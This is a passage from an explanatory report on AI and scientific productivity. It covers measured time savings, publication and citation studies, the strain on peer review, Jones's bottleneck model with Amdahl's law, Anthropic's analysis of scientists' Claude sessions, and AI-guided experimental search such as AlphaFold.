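Measured time savings are clearest for narrow tasks whose answers are easy to check. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 clinical research coordinators copied details from the plans of clinical trials into a spreadsheet. Each coordinator filled in the spreadsheet from scratch for one plan and, for another, checked and corrected a spreadsheet that AI had already filled in. The median time was 90 minutes with AI and 150 minutes without it, a reduction of 40 per cent. The mean fell by 47 minutes, or about 28 per cent. These times include checking, so they cover nearly all the labour involved.

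*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* reports a less certain result for a similar task. In a small randomised trial, people extracted data from papers on infectious diseases. AI cut the average time by about 23 per cent, or 7.9 minutes, but the confidence interval runs from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster. Accuracy was perfect with and without AI, but the trial included only 20 extractions.

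AI can also improve accuracy and speed together. *Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI* (2025) describes a randomised evaluation of PowerGPT, a tool that helps choose a statistical test and calculate how many patients a clinical trial needs. For one common test of survival times, people without the tool calculated only 9.1 per cent of sample sizes correctly. With it, accuracy was at least 81.2 per cent for every type of test, and people finished sooner. However, these were set questions with known answers, and much of the difficulty in real research is deciding which question to ask.

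Nobody has shown a saving of this kind for a whole research project. The scientists in OpenAI's survey thought they did AI-assisted tasks 1.9 times as fast, which amounts to saving 47 per cent of their time. If they overestimated the saving by as much as METR's developers did, about 39 percentage points, the real saving would be 8 per cent. There is no particular reason to expect the same error for different work and newer tools, but an error of that size would remove most of the claimed gain.

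The age of the tools limits all these results. Wang and colleagues ran their experiment in 2024, Thakkar and colleagues used a model from June 2024, and the slowdown among developers dates from early 2025. Even METR's follow-up began in August 2025, more than a year ago. Better models should produce a larger share of usable answers and reduce the time spent on repairs. The older results are therefore a poor guide to the size of today's savings, though they are more useful as evidence of how far people's impressions of their speed can differ from measured times.

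Newer trials will be harder to run because working without AI is becoming less attractive to participants. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and tasks that participants cannot choose. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

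## More papers, and whether they add more knowledge

If AI saves scientists time, they may publish more. Publication databases cover millions of scientists, far more than any trial, but these scientists weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so differences in their output may have other causes. The number of papers also measures progress only if the average paper adds as much knowledge as before. If a scientist publishes 36 per cent more papers and each adds 27 per cent less knowledge, the total contribution stays about the same (1.36 × 0.73 ≈ 1).

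The number of papers could grow faster than knowledge even if no one does worse research. When writing takes less effort, scientists can write up small results that they would once have left unpublished, or split one project into two papers. These papers usually add less knowledge each, though some small results are useful, such as a failed experiment that others no longer need to repeat.

### Authors who write with AI

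*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They came from the archives arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

To detect AI writing, Kusumegi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the words in the two versions. They used the differences to estimate whether a language model had helped write later abstracts. An author counted as an adopter from the date of their first abstract that scored above a threshold. The researchers then compared how many preprints adopters posted each month before and after that date, using similar authors who had not adopted AI to account for general trends.

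Adopting AI was associated with a rise in output of 36.2 per cent on arXiv, 52.9 per cent on bioRxiv and 59.8 per cent on SSRN. The rise was largest among authors who probably find writing in English hardest. On bioRxiv it was 89.3 per cent for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 40 per cent for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Names are a crude guide to first language, but this pattern would be expected if AI helped mainly with writing.

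### Scientists who use AI as a research method

A better-known figure is that scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers. It comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They looked for papers that used AI as a research method, such as a neural network that classifies medical scans, rather than for AI-written text.

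Their sample was 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model called BERT to recognise AI research from titles and abstracts, and checked it against 1,320 papers labelled by experts. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of AI papers that it found, was 0.875 out of 1. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75 per cent of the sample.

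Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Most of the period they studied predates language models. The patterns they could check in papers from 2023 onwards were similar, but those years are too few to follow scientists' careers.

### How much of the difference AI causes

Scientists who publish a lot are more likely to count as AI users even if AI does not make them more productive. Suppose every paper had the same 0.75 per cent chance of using AI. A scientist with five papers would have about a 4 per cent chance of at least one AI paper, and a scientist with 50 would have a 31 per cent chance.

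Hao and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing 11,019 scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers with scientists who had similar records up to then but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users published 9.61 per cent more papers a year and received 24.45 per cent more citations. Matching therefore reduces the difference in papers from threefold to about 10 per cent. Even this remaining difference may not be due to AI, since a scientist who takes it up in year three may have just joined a better-equipped laboratory. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

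Kusumegi and colleagues compare authors with their own earlier output, which removes lasting differences between prolific and less prolific people but not changes that happen at the same time as adoption. For example, an author may start using AI because they suddenly have many finished experiments to write up. The dating method adds to the problem because adoption can be detected only when an author posts something, so the recorded date may tend to fall at the start of a busy period. Kusumegi and colleagues state that they do not identify a causal effect and list this problem among the study's limitations.

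Detectors also make mistakes. They miss AI text that authors have edited heavily, which puts those authors in the comparison group and makes the measured difference too small. False alarms can make it too large, because prolific authors are more likely to be counted as adopters by mistake. If a detector wrongly flagged 2 per cent of human-written abstracts, an author who had written ten without AI would have an 18 per cent chance of having at least one flagged. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia that shares the paper's title, attributes the detectors' poor reputation to their use on individual texts. Dating an author's adoption also requires judging individual texts. Kusumegi and colleagues repeated their analysis with other detection methods and thresholds and found a rise every time, though its size varied.

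Fields that use AI may also publish more for other reasons. Kusumegi and colleagues left out core AI research, which was growing fast anyway. Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics, and found that AI users published more in each of the six remaining disciplines. But publication rates may also differ within a discipline. Medicine, for example, includes both radiologists who analyse existing scans and surgeons who spend years on one clinical trial.

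AI probably helped authors post more preprints, especially those who struggle with English, though the exact percentages are doubtful. The threefold difference mostly reflects who uses AI, so it is a poor estimate of how much AI helps them.

### Polished prose as a sign of quality

Kusumegi and colleagues also asked whether complex writing is still associated with good research. They measured complexity by the length of sentences and words, and treated publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough sign of quality. Preprints without signs of AI were more likely to be published if their writing was more complex, while AI-assisted preprints were less likely to be. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference.

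Their explanation is that sophisticated prose used to take effort and a command of the subject, but with a language model it takes very little of either. Editors who can no longer judge a paper by its prose may rely more on the reputation of its authors and their institutions, which would disadvantage the authors whose output rose most.

More recent data from one journal point the same way. Cohen reports in *AI is flooding peer review* that submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* rose by 42 per cent after ChatGPT appeared. The journal's editors analysed 6,957 submissions from January 2021 to February 2026 and found that those with more AI-written text were harder to read and more often rejected. This doesn't show that AI made the papers worse, because authors with weaker results may use it more.

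### The load on peer review

When the same scientists write more papers, the number of people who can review them stays the same. In ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026), the body that organises reviewing for the main conferences on language technology gives figures for two rounds of submissions:

| | January 2026 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,518 | 17,087 | +62% |
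| Reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 | +23% |
| Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers | 1,415 | 1,424 | +1% |

At ACL Rolling Review, each area chair had about seven papers to handle in January and twelve in May. The service responded by requiring authors to do more reviewing. Part of the rise may be seasonal, since different conferences draw on different rounds, and part comes from the growth of the field.

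Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, have also grown quickly. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, put the 2026 total at 30,709, 42 per cent more than in 2025. Raffel, in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, gives around 40,000, so the exact number is uncertain.

A conference that received 20,000 submissions and gave each one three two-hour reviews would need 120,000 hours of reviewing. If submissions rose to 30,000 and reviewers still had only 120,000 hours, the conference could either shorten each review to 80 minutes or give each paper two reviews instead of three.

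The effect of losing a review can be estimated from an experiment at NeurIPS in 2014, in which two committees independently judged the same papers. Their average scores had a correlation of 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, and the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. Arbuzov and colleagues fitted a simple model to this result. In their model, the correlation between two committees that each collect n reviews per paper is

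correlation = 1 / (1 + 2.45/n)

where 2.45 is the random variation in one review relative to the real variation in quality between papers. With three reviews the correlation is 0.55, and with two it falls to 0.45. Acceptance would therefore depend more on which reviewers a paper happened to get. If the conference still accepted 5,000 papers, the number of rejections would rise from 15,000 to 25,000, and many of the rejected papers would go to another conference, where they would need reviewing again.

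But reviewing capacity can also grow. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that submissions to the AAAI conference roughly doubled to nearly 29,000 for 2026, while its programme committee tripled to 28,000 people. Recruiting reviewers is harder where many authors lack the experience to review. ICLR found that about 20 per cent of its 2026 submissions had no author on its reviewing committee. Those that reached full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. For 2027, ICLR has limited submissions from authors who have never published at a major venue and capped everyone else at 20 submissions each. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the rule for new authors and estimate that it would save only about 4 per cent of reviewing hours.

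AI could also take on part of the reviewing. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial in which AAAI used AI to review real submissions across the whole conference. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) notes that participants rated these reviews well on technical points but saw them as an addition to human reviews, not a replacement. Some reviewers already use AI against the rules. In 2026 the machine learning conference ICML rejected 497 papers after it caught reviewers using AI after agreeing not to.

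### Individual gains and the breadth of science

Hao and colleagues argue that AI helps individual scientists but narrows what science as a whole studies. To measure breadth, they used a language model to map every paper, placing those on similar subjects close together. Within each discipline, they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random, found the centre of each group and measured the distance from it to the farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times. The typical distance was 4.63 per cent shorter for AI papers. AI papers covered a narrower range of subjects in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields.

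This is a difference between two groups of papers, not a measured change in science over time. Since AI papers make up less than 1 per cent of the total, they narrow science only if scientists abandon other topics to write them. Papers that share a method also share vocabulary, which might place them closer together on the map even when their subjects differ.

Other evidence suggests that AI can broaden research. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted language models cited 11.9 per cent more books, as well as newer and slightly less famous work. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research that adopted AI scored higher on measures of novelty, though the result depended on how researchers used it. These findings don't contradict the narrowing that Hao and colleagues report, because a paper can draw on unusual sources and still address a question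 that many others are studying.

Crowding can increase the number of papers while reducing the number of questions answered. Suppose ten teams work on ten different questions, and each has a 30 per cent chance of an answer this year, so the field can expect three answers. AI then raises the chance to 60 per cent on one question for which there is plenty of data. If only the team already working on it used AI, the field could expect 3.3 answers. But four other teams switch to that question because doing so doubles their chance of a publishable result, which leaves nobody working on four of the original ten. The five teams on the popular question can expect three papers between them and the other five teams 1.5, so the total rises from 3 to 4.5. But the papers on the popular question all answer the same thing, so the expected number of different questions answered falls from 3 to about 2.5.

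The field may still be better off if the popular question matters more than the others. In this example, the answer to that question must be worth more than about three times as much as any other for the field to gain more from the four teams switching to it than from leaving it to one team with AI. Scientists who move to the same topics may simply be recognising which are most promising.

Hao and colleagues tested a version of this reply on 1,883 topics. If AI users chose the most promising topics, AI should be more common where earlier research without AI had been influential. They found almost no such relationship, and none between AI use and funding priorities. AI was instead more common in topics whose papers mentioned data more often, and this correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 since 2023. They worry that scientists will neglect questions with little data, such as the origins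 of natural phenomena.

However, past citations reflect how valuable a topic was before AI and don't measure how much AI could now achieve there. Plentiful data can make a topic promising. For example, AlphaFold could learn to predict protein shapes because biologists had worked out many of them by experiment. Hao and colleagues also compared 252 subfields and found that broader ones were neither more nor less influential than narrow ones. They take this to mean that diversity does no harm, but the result gives just as little evidence that narrowing does.

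## How unassisted tasks limit the gain

If AI speeds up part of a research project, the remaining work increasingly limits the project's speed. The laboratory whose computing cluster was full was an extreme case, because faster coding added no results. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a model that covers less extreme cases and gives a figure for the largest gain AI could bring.

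### A model of research tasks

The model treats research as a range of tasks, such as choosing a question, collecting data and writing up the results. People can do all of these tasks, and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do a share γ (gamma) of them. A laboratory has a fixed budget, cannot change the prices of labour and machines, and divides its money among the tasks to make the most progress.

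The laboratory uses a machine for a task only if the machine does more work per dollar than a person, so a cheap system can take over a task that people do better. For example, a researcher who costs $60 an hour might label 30 images in that time. A program that costs $6 an hour is then worth using if it labels more than three images an hour.

The rate of progress depends on how much work gets done on each task:

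progress per year = ζ × Z^φ × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Z is the outcome the researchers want to improve, such as survival from a type of cancer, and r is the amount of work done on one task. The constant ζ and the exponent φ have the same roles as δ and φ in the idea production function. That function used a single number, S, for all research effort, and here an average over the tasks replaces S.

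The parameter θ (theta) determines the kind of average, and the lower it is, the more the weakest tasks limit overall output. For two tasks with outputs of 1 and 100, a θ of 1 gives the ordinary average, 50.5. As θ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, 10. A θ of −1 gives the harmonic mean, which is just under 2. As θ tends to minus infinity, the result falls towards 1, the output of the weaker task.

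Jones assumes that θ is below zero, so there is always a limit to how much improving one stage of research can raise the total. The model by Agrawal and colleagues multiplies the stages together, which corresponds to a θ of 0. With that value, a large enough improvement in one stage can raise the total without limit.

### The limit with perfect machines

Let s be the share of the research budget that goes to machines. If machines become k times as productive at the tasks they already do, the rate of progress rises by a factor of

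(1 − s + s × k^(−b))^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

As k grows, the term that contains it shrinks to nothing, and the factor approaches (1 − s)^(−1/b).

Labour makes up about two thirds of research spending in US and OECD statistics, so Jones mostly sets s at one third. With θ at −1, b is 1/2 and the limit is (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25. Even if every computer, telescope and centrifuge in research became infinitely productive, progress would be only a little more than twice as fast. Machines ten times as productive as today's would already provide more than half of that gain, making progress 1.68 times as fast, and machines a hundred times as productive would make it 2.04 times as fast.

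The figure of 2.25 is the product of two equal gains. Suppose the laboratory at first spends its money as before. The machine tasks now have unlimited output, but the human tasks limit the harmonic mean, so progress rises only by a factor of 1/(1 − 1/3), or 1.5. The laboratory then moves the third of its budget that it no longer needs for machines to the human tasks. Their share rises from two thirds of the budget to all of it, and progress rises by another factor of 1.5.

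The gain from moving money is the less certain of the two because Jones assumes, for simplicity, that research labour is equally productive at every task and that its price stays the same. A hospital that saves money on scanners may not be able to hire more surgeons for its trials at the old wage. Its gain would then be closer to 1.5.

AI is also only one kind of machine, and much of the spending that doesn't go on labour pays for buildings, electricity and materials. If AI does half of the machine tasks, it accounts for one sixth of the budget, and the limit falls to (5/6)^(−2), or 1.44. The limits for other values of θ follow from the same formula:

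| θ | b | All machines become perfect (s = 1/3) | Only AI becomes perfect (half of machine tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 1/3 | 3.38 | 1.73 |
| −1 | 1/2 | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| −3 | 3/4 | 1.72 | 1.28 |
| towards minus infinity | 1 | 1.50 | 1.20 |

The bottom row describes fixed proportions, where each unit of progress needs a set amount of every task. Extra machine output is then useless by itself, and the whole gain comes from the money saved. The formula becomes 1/(1 − s), which also applies to working time. A researcher freed from a task that took a third of the week can do 1.5 times as much of everything else.

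### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists know this sum as Amdahl's law. If a share p of a program's running time becomes k times as fast, the whole program speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/k)

If a program runs for 100 seconds and a programmer makes the part that takes 60 of them ten times as fast, the whole program takes 46 seconds, which is about 2.2 times as fast. Even if that part took no time, the other 40 seconds would remain, so the program could run at most 2.5 times as fast.

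Jones compares Amdahl's law to the case θ = −1, since the overall speed is a harmonic mean of the speeds of the parts. Yet his formula becomes Amdahl's law only when b is 1, which means fixed proportions. The two statements are consistent because Amdahl's law gives the gain at θ = −1 before the laboratory reallocates its money, and under fixed proportions after it does. If the laboratory can reallocate money at θ = −1, the limit on the gain is the square of Amdahl's limit.

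Amdahl's law therefore gives a conservative estimate of how much AI speeds up research. It fits a scientist who has to do the same steps in the same amounts for every paper, but it underestimates the gain for a laboratory that can do more of the steps that AI has made easier, for example by running a thousand simulations to choose three experiments.

### Taking over human tasks

In these calculations, people keep all the tasks they do now. AI can have a much larger effect if it takes over some of those tasks, because that removes the bottleneck.

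Automating more tasks adds little, however, if machines do them only slightly more cheaply than people. Let ρ (rho) be the share of today's human tasks that people still do. If machines take over the rest but are no better on average than they are now, progress speeds up by a factor of (ρ + (1 − ρ) × s/γ)^(−1/b). In Jones's example, machines already do half of all tasks, s is one third and θ is −1. Complete automation then makes progress 2.25 times as fast, which matches the earlier figure only by coincidence. These values imply that machines are four times as cost-effective as people at the tasks they do. If machines were only as cost-effective as people, s would equal γ, and automating all research would not speed up progress.

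Very large gains need AI that is both widely usable and highly productive. If machines become infinitely good and people still do a share ρ of their present tasks, the limit is (ρ × (1 − s))^(−1/b). With s at one third and θ at −1, this is (2ρ/3)^(−2). The middle column of the following table uses that formula, and the columns on either side show how much depends on θ:

| Human tasks automated | θ = −1/2 | θ = −1 | Fixed proportions |
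|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (ρ = 0.75) | 8 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 50% (ρ = 0.5) | 27 times | 9 times | 3 times |
| 90% (ρ = 0.1) | 3,375 times | 225 times | 15 times |

Jones uses a tenfold gain as the threshold for "transformative" AI because the industrial revolution raised economic growth by roughly that much. For (2ρ/3)^(−2) to reach 10, 2ρ/3 must be no more than 1/√10, or about 0.32. That puts ρ at 0.47 or less, so AI has to take over at least 53 per cent of human research tasks. With less automation than that, no amount of machine intelligence can produce a tenfold gain. As automation rises above 53 per cent, the required intelligence drops quickly. At 60 per cent automation, machines have to become roughly a hundred times as productive as they are now, and at 80 per cent roughly ten times.

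Jones applies this result to what Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of AI systems that would work faster than people. If θ is −1 and more than half of human research tasks need work outside a computer, no number of these systems could produce a tenfold gain.

The threshold of about one half depends on the value of θ. Automating 30 per cent of human tasks would be enough for a tenfold gain if θ is −1/2, but it would take 85 per cent under fixed proportions.

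All these factors describe the jump in progress when AI improves. Where φ is below 1, as the evidence on transistors and the wider economy suggests, growth then slows again unless AI keeps improving or research spending keeps rising.

### Evidence on θ

The main estimate of θ comes from an earlier study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who analysed hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found θ below zero in every field and close to −1 in the median one. They estimated it from differences between the people who did the research, not between machines. Jones mentions this in a footnote and argues that the same principles apply.

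That is a fairly large assumption. A weak co-author can damage a paper in ways that are hard to undo, while a laboratory can discard a bad answer from an AI system and ask again. If machine errors are easier to contain, θ may be closer to zero for machines than for people. But co-authors can cover for one another in ways that an AI system confined to one task cannot, which would point to a lower θ. Applying the estimate to machines also requires extrapolating well beyond anything Ahmadpoor and Jones observed, because researchers differ from one another far less than a person differs from a computer that calculates a million times as fast.

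Researchers could test this directly by improving an AI system at one task at a time and measuring the effect on finished projects. Jones suggests using benchmarks for this. PaperBench, for example, splits the replication of 20 machine learning papers into 8,316 tasks that can be graded separately. At the time of his paper, the best AI system could replicate 21 per cent of the work. That score is now old, but researchers could still use the list of tasks to learn which failures stop a whole replication and which hardly matter.

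Jones also said in his talk for the San Francisco Fed that calculations per dollar had grown by a factor of about 10^17 over five decades, but he doubts that economics has sped up even tenfold.

As a rough illustration, suppose that calculation made up 10 per cent of economists' work before computers became cheap. With θ at 0, a 10^17-fold gain in the speed of that work would have made economics about 50 times as fast. With θ at −1 the overall gain would have been at most 23 per cent, and under fixed proportions 11 per cent. Hardly anyone would claim that economics advances 50 times as fast as it did in the 1970s, so the history is evidence against a θ close to zero. But nobody could tell a gain of 23 per cent from one of 11 per cent in the record of a whole discipline, so the history doesn't show how far below zero θ is.

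The comparison also has two weaknesses. Before computers, economists ran small regressions rather than spending lifetimes on million-observation ones by hand, so computers saved much less labour than the comparison suggests. And if the questions in economics have become harder, as we would expect from the research on diminishing returns, computers may have prevented a slowdown that nobody can see.

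### What scientists use Claude for

The model needs data on which tasks AI can do and how much time those tasks take. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) tries to estimate both from real use. Its lead authors are Jones, Johannes Hermle and Lukas Althoff. They analysed 207,049 research sessions from personal accounts between 2 August and 30 September 2026. Of these, 128,914 took place in Claude's general interfaces and 78,135 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

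They sorted the sessions using SciNet, a dataset that Althoff built with Cristian Alamos. It divides science into 34 fields and 7,262 tasks and estimates how many hours a year researchers spend on each task. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (박, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study, Althoff and Alamos used a language model to build SciNet, patterned it on the US Labor Department's database of occupations, and checked it against thousands of papers and laboratory protocols.

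To protect users' privacy, another language model assigned each session to a field and a task, and the researchers kept only these labels. In a test on 5,000 artificial transcripts with known answers, the model chose the right field 83 per cent of the time and the right task 69 per cent of the time, so results for single tasks are unreliable. The broader patterns look more reliable, because the correlations changed by no more than 0.04 when the researchers used only the sessions that the model had classified with high confidence.

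The clearest pattern is that scientists' use of Claude doesn't match how they spend their research time. The table combines figures from 박 and from IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, a Chinese news report. It leaves out four smaller kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
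| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives as the main finding that scientists use Claude mostly where it already works well, not on the problems they consider hardest. Anthropic scored every task by how well AI could in theory perform it. Tasks in the top fifth accounted for two to four times as many sessions as their share of research time would suggest. Tasks in the bottom fifth, which include most physical work, hardly appeared. In an accompanying survey, 528 scientists rated generating ideas and gathering data as the most important parts of their work, but used AI less for both.

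The differences between fields are just as large. Computer scientists make up 4.3 per cent of the world's researchers but account for 32.7 per cent of the research sessions in Claude Code. Specialists in AI and machine learning make up 1.2 per cent of researchers but account for 15.2 per cent of the sessions. Chemists and medical researchers account for a smaller share of Claude use than of the world's researchers.

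Data analysis and writing take up 43.6 per cent of research time. If AI did both instantly and for free, Jones's formulas imply that research would become 1.8 times as fast under fixed proportions and 3.1 times as fast with θ at −1. If AI did everything except gather data, research would become at most 3.5 times as fast in the first case and 12 times as fast in the second. These estimates leave out the cost of equipment, but they show why further improvements in data analysis would soon stop helping a scientist who waits months for data.

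### Anthropic's scenarios

The study also uses an economic model to estimate how much faster research could become. In one scenario, scientists make full use of AI's present abilities. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that AI would then take over 27 to 52 per cent of the hours researchers spend on a new study, with a median of 38 per cent. Research output would rise by a factor of 2.02 in statistics and 1.96 in computer science. In a more ambitious scenario, AI does every non-physical step, and output in these two fields rises by a factor of 15 to 16.

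The figures for present abilities are close to what Amdahl's law gives. If AI takes over 27 per cent of the hours, and people use the saved time for more research of the same kind, output rises by a factor of 1.37. The factor is 1.61 for 38 per cent of the hours and 2.08 for 52 per cent. Statistics and computer science are probably near the top of this range, and their gains of about a factor of 2 match the result for fixed proportions. With θ at −1, a 52 per cent share could raise output by a factor of up to 4.3, so the estimate for today's AI seems to be based on quite strong bottlenecks.

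Under fixed proportions, output doubles whenever the work left to people halves. A 16-fold gain therefore means that people work only about 6 per cent of the original research hours. With θ at −1, the same gain would leave them a quarter of the hours. The scenario covers only the non-physical steps, as 박 explains, although 新智元 describes it as complete automation. Research in statistics and computer science has few physical steps. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, notes that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. If physical work took up 40 per cent of the hours in a field, Amdahl's law would limit the gain to 2.5 times even if AI did all the other work.

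新智元 also converts the median of 38 per cent into nearly two days of a five-day week. That overstates the saving for most scientists, because SciNet attributes 63.4 per cent of researchers' time to teaching, reviewing and other work outside research. In a 40-hour week this leaves 14.6 hours for research, and saving 38 per cent of that would free about five and a half hours. Scientists in Google's survey said they already saved nearly seven hours a week. They may do more research than average, have counted time saved on teaching and administration, or have overestimated the saving, as programmers did in METR's trial.

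According to 박, the scenarios are presented as the results of assumptions, not as forecasts. Of these assumptions, the one that most affects the near-term estimate is the score for what AI can do, which comes from a language model's judgements. If the model overrates AI on tasks that look easy on paper, the estimated gain is too high. Nobody has yet checked the scores against controlled trials on the same tasks. The sample also leaves out scientists who use Claude through a university or employer account. IT之家 reports that the survey covered mainly life and health scientists who were already active users of AI.

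### When the list of tasks changes

Both Jones's model and the calculations from SciNet start from a fixed list of tasks, but researchers can change the list. A sociologist who used to interview people might instead study public online discussions, which AI can do much more to help collect. 박 similarly distinguishes between kinds of data gathering. AI use is lowest when data must be collected physically, as with clinical or biochemical data, and can be high when the work is purely digital.

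Removing a bottleneck can raise productivity more than improving AI. With θ at −1 and very capable machines, halving the work that only people can do raises the limit on the gain fourfold. But any method that avoids the bottleneck has to answer the same question. Online discussions show what people choose to write in public, which may differ from what they would say in a private interview. If sociologists switched from interviews to online discussions only to save time, they would publish more but might learn less about their original question.

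New tools can also add to the tasks that people must do unassisted. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who points out that computers transformed central tasks in particle physics while people kept a large share of the important work. With AI, the most obvious new task is checking its output. Jones expects laboratories to add verification steps in projects where one error can ruin the result, and people may have to do some of them.

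Even a small amount of checking by people lowers the limit considerably once AI does nearly everything else. With θ at −1, research could become at most 225 times as fast if people kept 10 per cent of their present tasks. If checking raised that share to 15 per cent, the limit would fall to 100 times. Reliable automatic checks would therefore be most valuable in fields where AI already does most of the work.

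## Sciences that depend on experiments

Many problems in biology, chemistry and materials science are searches. For example, researchers make and test candidate molecules to find the few that may kill a dangerous bacterium or store energy cheaply. There are more than 10^60 possible molecules, so a laboratory can test only a tiny fraction. AI can help by predicting which candidates are most likely to work.

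Many scientists already report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, but a good ranking lets the same number of tests produce more discoveries.

### Fewer tests for each success

Agrawal and colleagues describe this search with two of the four terms in their model of scientific productivity: γ (gamma), the chance that a test succeeds, and δ (delta), the number of tests a scientist can carry out in a given time. Both letters had other meanings in earlier formulas. On average, a team needs 1/γ tests to find a candidate that works.

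Suppose a laboratory can run 100 tests a month and one candidate in 1,000 works. It needs about 1,000 tests, or ten months, for each success. If AI ranks the candidates so well that one in 100 of those tested works, each success takes about 100 tests, or one month. The laboratory goes from 1.2 successes a year to 12 without new equipment. If AI instead suggested ten times as many candidates of the old quality, the laboratory would still have 1.2 successes a year, because it could still run only 100 tests a month.

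The tenfold gain may shrink at the next stage. If each success needs months of further study and the laboratory can study only six successes a year, its useful output rises fivefold. The model also assumes that every test is decisive, but a molecule that sticks to the right protein in a dish may still be toxic. It keeps γ constant during a search, but a good ranking puts the best candidates first, so later tests succeed less often.

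Agrawal and colleagues also assume that a team has enough scientists to test every idea it comes up with. If γ then rises tenfold, a tenth of the scientists can do the testing, but the team makes no more discoveries because it has no more questions or ideas than before. Total output rises only if the other scientists find new problems to work on.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has named three conditions under which AI should be good at a search: there are too many possibilities to try them all, there is a clear measure of success, and there is enough real or simulated data to train a model. Predicting a protein's shape meets all three, but predicting whether a drug will help a patient meets at most the first two.

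### Combining distant fields

AI might also widen the search by connecting ideas that are rarely known to the same person. Thirty ideas can be combined in more than a billion ways, and a researcher trained in one field will think of few combinations that draw on another field.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations fail more often but bring larger advances and profits. AI raises the chance of success at every distance, especially for distant combinations. But it also helps competitors, so each innovation earns money for a shorter time before a rival replaces it. As firms automate more of their research, they may therefore try more distant combinations at first and then, past a certain point, return to closer ones.

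Knowledge could still grow faster after that point, because small advances would come more often. In the simulation, however, growth slows if firms retreat far enough. These results are theoretical and use no data on actual firms. They also depend on firms profiting from temporary monopolies, so they probably apply better to drug companies than to universities.

AI may also connect fields without bringing their researchers together. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) examined how AlphaFold affected collaboration between structural biologists, who study the shapes of proteins, and computer scientists. The effect weakened from 2022 to 2024, possibly because easier-to-use versions of the software let biologists work without a computer scientist.

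### What AlphaFold replaced

Before AlphaFold, researchers usually had to find a protein's shape by experiment. In X-ray crystallography, they grow a crystal of the protein and work out its shape from how the crystal scatters X-rays. In cryo-electron microscopy, they freeze many copies of the protein and combine images of them. One structure could take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s, such experiments have produced about 130,000 different structures, which cover less than 0.1 per cent of known proteins.

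Every two years, teams compete to predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. Until 2016 the winners' average score rarely exceeded 40 out of 100. AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and its successor AlphaFold2 scored nearly 90 in 2020, making it about as accurate as an experiment. In July 2021 DeepMind released 365,000 predicted structures for free, and a year later it had released more than 200 million.

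AlphaFold came close to solving the problem that the contest measures. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* points out that this problem is only part of structural biology. Many proteins work as parts of larger molecular machinery.

### What happened to structural biology

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that researchers kept determining protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate after AlphaFold's release. They counted new structures deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, up to early 2024. Leading journals also kept publishing experimental structures about as often as before. Over 60 per cent of the last deposits in the study used data collected after the release, so researchers were not merely finishing old projects.

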